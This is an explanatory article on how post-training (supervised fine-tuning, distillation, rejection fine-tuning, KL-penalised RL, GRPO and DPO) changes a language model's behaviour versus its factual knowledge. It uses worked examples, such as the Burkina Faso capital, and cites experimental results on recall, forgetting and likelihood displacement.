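# Changing a pretrained language model's behaviour without teaching it new facts

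## Pretraining, post-training, and the difference between a fact and a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. The result is called a pretrained model or base model. In post-training, they train it further to shape how it responds, including whether it answers a question, what tone it uses, when it refuses, and how readily it expresses uncertainty.

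Factual knowledge here means facts that a model can produce from its weights alone. Most of it is learned during pretraining. Behaviour means what the model tends to do with a given input, and much of post-training aims to change behaviour without changing factual knowledge. It is hard to establish whether a method has done this, because wrong answers with different causes can look the same.

### Why a base model continues instead of answering

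A base model has learned what text tends to follow other text. On a web page, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a list of links. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert's textbook on post-training, gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the fact and differed only in their behaviour around it.

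Sometimes the continuation does not address the request at all. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might instead explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing the pattern of a random web page.

The usual fix relies partly on the layout of the training examples. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes how developers put one label before the user's text and another before the reply in every example, so that the model learns to continue any text in that layout with something that looks like a reply. A base model can do this to a limited extent without such training. If the prompt is already a dialogue with a helpful assistant, the most likely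 continuation is what such an assistant would say, which is why Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes pretrained models as usable, if rudimentary, assistants.

### The stages of post-training

According to *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), three kinds of training make up most post-training today. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference tuning trains the model on judgements that one response is better than another; its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

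The amount of post-training data varies enormously. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, began with roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million, then a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several 2026 recipes train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Post-training also takes a growing share of computing. Lambert shows an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. This growth makes it less safe to assume that post-training only rearranges what the model learned in pretraining.

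### Three ways to miss a capital city

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Burkina Faso and the reply does not contain the right answer, Ouagadougou.

The model may lack the fact, with nothing in its weights linking Burkina Faso to Ouagadougou. It then produces a plausible name, perhaps Bobo-Dioulasso, the second-largest city. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows why pretraining leaves such gaps even when the training text contains no errors. An arbitrary fact follows no pattern, unlike spelling or grammar, so a model needs to see it repeatedly to learn it. In the paper's simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The Ouagadougou example is simple but unlikely, because capitals appear so often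 in training text that models rarely get them wrong.

A model can also have a fact and seldom say it. Asked a hundred times for the capital of Burkina Faso, it might answer Ouagadougou twice. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the passage leading up to it, could supply it more than half the time in at least one of two tasks. It counted the fact as known only if the model could also answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. Two of the four were in reverse, such as asking which country has Ouagadougou as its capital. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third. When the models generated intermediate reasoning before answering,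 they recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly.

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "encoded" after a single success but a single failure is enough to rule it out as "known". The gap remains when the hard reverse questions are excluded, though. On forward questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and failed to recall about one in six.

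The remaining possibility is that the model has the fact but does not state it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines a case that arose outside the laboratory. Chinese developers train open-weight models such as Qwen and DeepSeek to censor certain political subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or change the topic, and sometimes they give false answers. They occasionally answer correctly, which is evidence that training suppressed the facts without removing them. The false answers are hard to grade because they look exactly like those of a model that lacks the facts.

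### What an accuracy score leaves out

A single reply from any of these three models would almost always get a grade of zero. A benchmark adds up many such grades, so you can't tell from the total what caused the zeros.

Counting refusals separately helps somewhat. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

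| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Overall, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it got about 24% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two models differ greatly in when they answer, and overall accuracy reflects almost none of that difference.

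Even the fuller count does not separate facts the model lacks from facts it failed to recall. The wrong answers include both, and the 52% without an answer may include some questions the model could have answered. Because a guess, unlike a refusal, has some chance of being right, training that merely turns refusals into guesses will raise accuracy without teaching the model any facts.

### Repeated sampling and pass@k

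One way to look for facts that a model seldom states is to ask many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the model that says Ouagadougou 2% of the time, the probability of never saying it in 128 replies is 0.98^128, or about 0.075. Its pass@128 is therefore about 92%, even though any single reply is very unlikely to contain the fact.

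In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew n = 200 samples for each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain at least one correct answer. Simply putting the observed success rate into the shorter formula gives a biased estimate, too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises. Their model Codex, which writes computer code, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

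The formula applies to each question separately, so it can give the wrong result when applied to a test's average success rate. If a model has a 2% chance of answering each question correctly in a single sample, pass@128 for the whole test is about 92%. If it always answers one question in fifty correctly and never answers the others correctly, the single-sample average and pass@128 are both 2%.

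A model can also get a short factual answer right by luck. There are only about 200 national capitals, so a model that picked one at random each time would have about a 47% chance of naming Ouagadougou at least once in 128 tries. A random string of text, by contrast, will hardly ever be a working program. For short factual answers, then, a high pass@k is weak evidence of knowledge unless the success rate is clearly higher than guessing would produce.

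Repeated failures to produce a fact also don't prove that the model lacks it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every plausible but incorrect one, scores both using the model, and defines knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. With two correct phrasings and three wrong cities there are six pairs, so if the correct answer scores higher in five, the model's knowledge for that question is 5/6. The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives to its output or from its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. On about 1,700 questions and three models of seven to nine billion parameters, a simple classifier reading the activations measured on average 40% more knowledge than any of the output-based scores. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above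 every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 samples. Because the classifier was trained separately, the result shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the model can use it.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known claim about how facts and behaviour divide between the two phases is the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training.

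"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from forums and how-to sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people judged the model's responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and those of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%. The model also tended to beat one fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

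This was striking evidence that a little data can change behaviour a great deal. It is only indirect evidence about knowledge, because people chose the response they preferred and the evaluation did not measure the model's factual knowledge before and after training. Lambert objects that gains on such chat evaluations often do not carry over to harder abilities. He also argues that base models given reinforcement learning on mathematics problems score higher across a range of reasoning tests, a change too large to call superficial. He does accept a milder version of the claim, that light post-training is mostly elicitation, which means getting a model to show reliably what it already had.

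Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the 2023 statement of the hypothesis left "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Supporters could therefore cite evidence that adaptation needs few examples, few changed parameters, or only a well-written prompt. Critics could take the same statement to mean that performance should level off after very little training, and then show that it does not. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Burkina Faso says Ouagadougou 2% of the time, and post-training raises that to 90%. Whether post-training taught the model something depends on whether "knowledge" means storing the answer or giving it dependably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed terms with a measure of how short a program can adapt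 the model to a task.

### LoRA, KL divergence and on-policy data

Three technical terms recur in descriptions of these methods.

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they have 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many as W. Small matrices can also store some facts, so LoRA can change more than the model's behaviour.

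KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a tuned model P and its starting point Q, it is the sum over possible outputs of P × log(P/Q). Suppose the only two outputs are Ouagadougou, which is right, and a wrong answer. Raising the probability of the right answer from 60% to 90% gives a divergence of about 0.23 (with natural logarithms), while raising it from 2% to 90% gives about 3.2. Many reinforcement learning recipes subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The divergence is averaged over the prompts used, so it can be small even if the model has become worse on a subject that none of those prompts covered.

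On-policy data consists of outputs sampled from the model being trained. Tülu 3's preference stage used on-policy data, but its supervised examples came largely from other models, including GPT-4o. This matters because text from a stronger model can contain facts that the model being trained hasn't learned.

### What depends on the diagnosis

Which data a developer should collect depends on why the model fails to give the capital. Calderon and colleagues argue that a fact the model never encoded calls for more pretraining data or a larger model, while a failure of recall calls for post-training or more computation when the model answers. If the model is declining to answer, the developer needs examples or preference pairs in which it answers such questions, and can build them from facts the model already has.

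The cause also limits what a method can achieve. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. With a 2% success rate, a batch of 128 samples will usually contain a correct answer to reinforce, but with a rate of zero, even a good reward won't help. Reinforcement learning would likewise fail on the facts that Gekhman and colleagues found in the activations but never in 1,000 samples, until some other method got the model to produce them.

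A wrong diagnosis can do harm, because a model that declined for lack of the fact will start inventing capitals if it is trained to stop declining. Making a model withhold more answers also has a drawback. When Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses disagreed, every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

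## Training on demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on next-token prediction again, using a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y. People write some of these responses, and other language models generate many more.

### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Training goes through each response one token at a time, with the prompt and the earlier tokens of the example as the model's input. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's next token, added up over the response:

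loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The logarithms add up to log p(y|x), the log-probability of the whole response, so the loss over a dataset is −Σ log p(y|x). After each batch of examples, an optimiser adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment.

For the model that says Ouagadougou 2% of the time, the loss on an example response that is just the name is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. The loss falls to about 0.1 once the model gives the name 90% of the time. Training on this loss only makes the example response more likely, and the training signal is strongest for responses that the model would rarely have given. Such a response may be in an unfamiliar style or state a fact that the model lacks, but the loss is calculated the same way in both cases.

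SFT cannot mark a response as bad. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of the example's token lowers the others, but how far each one falls depends on how likely it already was, not on whether it would have led to a good answer. If the question asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and the example begins "The capital is", training lowers the probability of opening with "Ouagadougou", which is correct, as well as "Bobo-Dioulasso", which is wrong, and it lowers the correct one more if the model favoured it. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes because, as *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) points out, the text before each token always comes from the demonstration.

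The SFT loss also does not protect anything the examples leave out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a toy model of two bell curves, one for old abilities and one for the new task. Minimising the SFT loss on new data alone drives the weight of the old curve to zero, even though the model could represent both. If a share λ of the training data comes from the old curve, the optimal weight for that curve is exactly λ. Real training usually stops well short of the optimum, so the result shows the direction of the change but not its size.

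### Distillation from a teacher

In distillation, the model in training (the student) learns to match the probabilities that another model (the teacher) assigns to every possible token at each position. These probabilities carry much more information than a written example, which supplies only one correct token per position.

The outcome depends on which way round the KL divergence goes. Forward KL averages over what the teacher would write, and reverse KL averages over what the student would write. Suppose a teacher answers the Burkina Faso question with the bare name 50% of the time, with a full sentence containing the name 49% of the time, and with the wrong city 1% of the time. Two students come out as follows:

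| Student's bare name / sentence / wrong city | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% / 1% / 1% | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| 35% / 35% / 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Forward KL favours the student that is wrong 30% of the time, because that student covers both of the teacher's correct forms, while reverse KL favours the one that has dropped a form and is almost always right. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that minimising forward KL is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the teacher's samples, so plain SFT on text sampled from a teacher is a form of forward KL training.

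A separate choice is who writes the text. In off-policy distillation the teacher writes it. In on-policy distillation the student writes it and the teacher supplies probabilities along the way. The cheapest and most common version, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), compares the two models only on the token that the student actually produced. With reverse KL this is already a form of reinforcement learning: *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) shows that the student in effect receives a reward for each token of

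log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

so it loses reward for any token that it favours more than the teacher does.

The teacher can be a copy of the student instead of a larger model. Joshi and colleagues describe self-distillation fine-tuning, in which this copy is updated slowly and has the demonstration in its prompt. The student answers without the demonstration, and the copy then scores the answer token by token. This allows on-policy training from a fixed set of demonstrations.

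### Rejection fine-tuning

The examples can also come from the model itself. In rejection fine-tuning, a developer samples several responses to each prompt, uses a program or another model to discard the wrong ones, and runs SFT on the rest.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt: a wrong answer (probability 0.90), a correct answer with no explanation (0.09), and a correct answer with a clear explanation (0.01). Rejection fine-tuning discards the wrong answer and leaves the other two in the ratio nine to one, so the target probabilities for training are 0, 0.90 and 0.10. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, of all the distributions that are always correct, this target has the smallest KL divergence from the model that produced the samples. By this measure, it is the smallest change that would make the model always right on that prompt.

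If all the samples for a prompt are wrong, the prompt drops out of the training set, so the method doesn't help with the questions the model fails most consistently. How often the developer draws new samples also matters. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that samples once, from the initial model, with one that samples again before every pass through the data. In the first version, the samples become less typical of the model's output as training proceeds.

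### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Rejection fine-tuning treats every accepted response as equally good. Reinforcement learning can use a graded reward r(x,y), which may come from a program that checks answers or from a model trained on human judgements. With the usual KL penalty, measured from a reference model π_ref (normally the model as it was before this stage of training), the objective is

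J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β sets the price of moving. For any one prompt, the best possible π has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective into an average, over responses sampled from π, of

r(x,y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Now define a new distribution

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r cancels π_ref and leaves

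J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x)

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Chen and colleagues credit this result to 2022 work by Tomasz Korbak and others. They use it to compare SFT, which minimises forward KL to the distribution its examples come from, with RL, which minimises reverse KL to π*.

The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Give the three responses above rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and set β to 0.5:

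| Response | π_ref | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.43 |
| Correct, unexplained | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.32 |
| Correct, explained | 0.01 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.546 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 2.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The best response is now 26 times as likely as before and the average reward has risen from 0.11 to 0.83, but the wrong answer is still the most common of the three. A model that always gave the best response would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence from the reference would be ln 100, or 4.6. The resulting penalty of 2.3 would make the objective lower than if the model had not changed. With β at 0.1, the penalty is small enough that the best response gets more than 99.9% of the probability.

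If the original model gives a response zero probability, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because the product is zero. In this sense, RL with a KL penalty reweights what the model could already say. Rejection fine-tuning is a limiting case. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, then as β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the original distribution restricted to correct responses.

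### What sampling can reach

A language model never assigns a string of tokens a probability of exactly zero, because the final step of the network converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. In practice, though, training on rewards is limited to the strings that turn up in sampling.

That limit can be tight. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt, or about 34 responses per problem. If the model's chance of producing a particular solution stayed at 1% per response, that solution would have only about a 29% chance of appearing at least once. At one in a million, it would almost never appear.

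The chance of sampling a given response changes with each update, though. Success with a method on easier problems can make the model more likely to use it on harder ones. Over many updates, a response that was once too rare to sample can become likely enough to appear.

Cheng and colleagues looked for such shifts by sorting solutions into "routes", such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. On 240 questions, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses followed a route that none of the base model's 16 responses to that question had used. On one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used binary search. Sixteen responses are too few to show that a route was new to the model, since a route the base model takes 5% of the time would be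 missing from all 16 in 44% of cases. Researchers still dispute whether RL extends what a model can do.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

RL requires a rule for turning sampled rewards into weight updates. Most of the experiments below use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024.

For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If two of eight responses are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25, so the correct responses have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then raises or lowers each response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, depending on whether the advantage is positive or negative. The original version also divides the advantage by the standard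 deviation of the group's rewards, but some later versions omit this step.

Developers may make several weight updates from one batch of responses, so the model drifts away from the version that generated them. GRPO limits this drift by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion since sampling. With a limit of 20%, once the probability of a token in a good response reaches 1.2 times its original value, raising it further does not improve the training objective.

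If all the responses in a group are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on that update. For a question that the model gets right 2% of the time, a group of eight contains a correct answer only about 15% of the time. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as a result, the set of prompts the model learns from changes throughout training, even though the dataset stays fixed.

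Many GRPO runs also leave out the KL penalty, so the formula for π* no longer describes their training goal. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward and under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) still ends at the always-correct model nearest to its starting point. One condition is that if the network can represent two models, it can also represent any mixture of them. Real networks do not satisfy this condition, so for them the theorem gives a reason to expect small changes but does not guarantee them.

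### Two ways to sort the methods

These methods differ in two ways that affect how they change a model. The training text can come from the model itself (on-policy) or from somewhere else (off-policy), and the method can use only good responses (positive-only) or also push the model away from worse ones (contrastive).

| | Positive-only | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-policy** | SFT on text from people or other models; distillation on a teacher's text | DPO and similar methods on pairs from other models |
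| **On-policy** | Rejection fine-tuning with fresh samples | GRPO |

Some methods don't fit neatly into the table. Rejection fine-tuning from a single batch of samples starts out on-policy and becomes less so with every update. On-policy distillation with reverse KL is closer to the contrastive column because it can lower the probability of a token, but it compares two models' probabilities rather than a good response with a bad one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and it is on-policy if the current model wrote both.

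Shenfeld and colleagues tested one method from each cell on science questions, using Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Alibaba. Their off-policy contrastive method was SimPO, a relative of DPO. The on-policy method that learned only from correct answers preserved the model's other abilities about as well as GRPO did, while SimPO behaved like SFT. In that experiment, how well the model kept its other abilities depended on the source of the training text rather than on whether it included bad examples.

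### Whether RL changes a model less than SFT

In the comparisons that Chen and colleagues ran, RL did far less damage than SFT. They trained models on one task at a time: following precise instructions (IFEval), answering general-knowledge questions (MMLU) or solving arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They then tested each model on the other tasks, and on mathematics and safety. The SFT examples came from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, with incorrect answers removed. The figures are percentage points:

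| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

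Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases, so the penalty does not explain the gap. Rejection fine-tuning on one initial batch of samples still caused severe forgetting, but drawing fresh samples at each pass through the data nearly eliminated it. Chen and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting to on-policy data.

The explanation Shenfeld and colleagues propose is that the further a model's outputs on the new task move from the original model's, the more it forgets elsewhere. Their cleanest evidence comes from a small image network that they trained to tell even digits from odd ones and then tested on pictures of clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many different sets of labels were equally right. KL divergence from the original network accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared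 with 71% in language models. When they used SFT to train the network on the correct labels that required the least movement, it forgot less than it did under RL. Lambert's textbook quotes only the 0.96, without mentioning that it comes from the digit network.

Other measurements fit the distance account less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their own runs. GRPO produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but among SFT runs a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. After training on MMLU, for example, a one-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39.3 but only 28.9 at 48.4. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved more of a Qwen model's earlier skills than SFT did, even though RL did not keep the model's outputs closer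 to the original's in KL divergence.

A more serious challenge is that SFT's forgetting may depend on its training settings. Joshi and colleagues repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, with different settings. SFT then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. In a second experiment, on choosing and calling software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced SFT's score on the new task by 1.03 points but left its score on older tasks 9.27 points higher. The tool-use test has 97 questions, so a developer who picked the settings with the best new-task score would have gained one correct answer and accepted much more forgetting.

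Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, with rejection fine-tuning. It reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same score on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, which gives the model more updates per pass and may explain the difference. They found that self-distillation tolerated a wider range of settings than SFT, so on-policy training may still be the safer default for a developer who can test only a few.

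Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, isolated the effect of the text's source more strictly. They distilled eight-billion-parameter Llama teachers into one-billion-parameter students and varied only whether the student or the teacher wrote the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the text made much less difference, and the best average accuracies on the new tasks were 72% for on-policy training and 73% for off-policy. These results are evidence against on-policy text as the general explanation, but they don't show that RL and SFT are equivalent, because the experiments involved no reward.

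Learning rates complicate many of the direct comparisons. Cheng and colleagues ran SFT at a rate 50 times that of RL. Rates are not strictly comparable between methods, but a gap of that size makes it hard to say how much of the extra forgetting comes from SFT itself. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, ran both methods until they stopped improving, starting from checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model they had pretrained. SFT on mathematics problems lowered the average on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it roughly unchanged. Averaging an SFT update with an RL update at every step also preserved the general scores, so off-policy examples need not cause forgetting when something else limits how much the model changes.

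RL can cause forgetting as well. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same mathematics problems. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Their explanation is that RL strengthens any strategy that works on the training problems, so a task that needs a different strategy can suffer. SFT strengthens only the strategies in its examples, so it matters which model wrote them. In their experiment, the examples came from a larger Qwen model, and SFT did much broader damage to Gemma than to Qwen.

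During RL, a model can lose some of the gains it has made on the task it is being trained on. Shen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base's success rate on mathematics problems rose by an average of 28.2 points from the start of training to each problem's peak, but had fallen 17.5 points from that peak by the end. Once the model stops solving a problem, it produces no correct samples for RL to reinforce, so RL cannot restore the lost ability. Mixing earlier correct solutions back into training cut the loss to 4.5 points and raised final accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%.

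Most of these experiments measure forgetting as a fall in benchmark scores, which does not establish that the model has lost knowledge. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational answers, fell from 41.6% to zero. Training on ten thousand puzzles could plausibly have erased that much ability, but it could also have taught the model to answer everything like a puzzle. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) documents a clear case of scores falling without a loss of ability. All 12 of its models fine-tuned to reason in Greek scored about three points lower on commonsense reasoning because of how the test elicited answers. The models still had the ability but expressed it differently when they wrote long responses.

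## Training on contrasts, and changing only part of a model

SFT makes everything in an example response more likely, including its tone and any facts in it. A contrastive objective instead trains on the difference between a wanted and an unwanted response, so much of what the two have in common cancels out. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say, for example, that a model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

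### From the reward formula to the DPO loss

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then use RL to make high-reward responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) combines these two steps into one.

It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. If y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, then

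P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The KL-regularised optimum ties each reward to probabilities, r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

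loss = −log σ(β(Δ_w − Δ_l))

Here Δ_w is log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x), the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, and Δ_l is the same for the rejected response. The quantity inside σ is the scaled margin. Training needs only a fixed set of pairs and the log-probabilities from two models. It doesn't need sampling or a separate reward model. On models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older RL algorithm, at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

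Each update raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x), weighted by β times σ(−margin). Without this weighting, the model could degenerate. The weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already separates well have little further effect.

### How the chosen response can become less likely

Before training on a pair of responses with β = 0.1, neither response's log-probability has changed, so the margin is zero and the DPO loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that training lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 10. The scaled margin is then 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.37, even though the chosen response is now only 14% as likely as before. The loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had risen by 4 and the rejected one's had fallen by 4.

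This common effect is called likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses falling in a small model, Pythia-410M, while the gap between them widens. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same effect on held-out data.

The loss allows the fall but does not cause it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, attribute it to similarity between the two responses. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers, so neither long responses nor conflicting examples could explain the result. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

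A made-up example with two dimensions shows how this can happen. A model scores each token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the model's internal state. Let "No" be (−1, 0), "Never" be (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" be (1, 0), so that the first number represents the yes-or-no meaning. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state along the difference between their vectors, (0.2, −1). Most of the negative meaning cancels in this difference, and the remainder points slightly towards "Yes". A step of five times the difference changes the scores by −1 for "No", −6.2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". If the model began at 85% "No", 10% "Never" and 5% "Yes", it ends at about 70% "No" and 30% "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5.2, but the model is also more likely to say "Yes", the opposite of what the developer wanted.

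For longer responses, the relevant similarity is between the model's internal states as it processes each response. Similar pairs are common. For example, UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains answers from different language models to the same prompts, and those answers often resemble each other.

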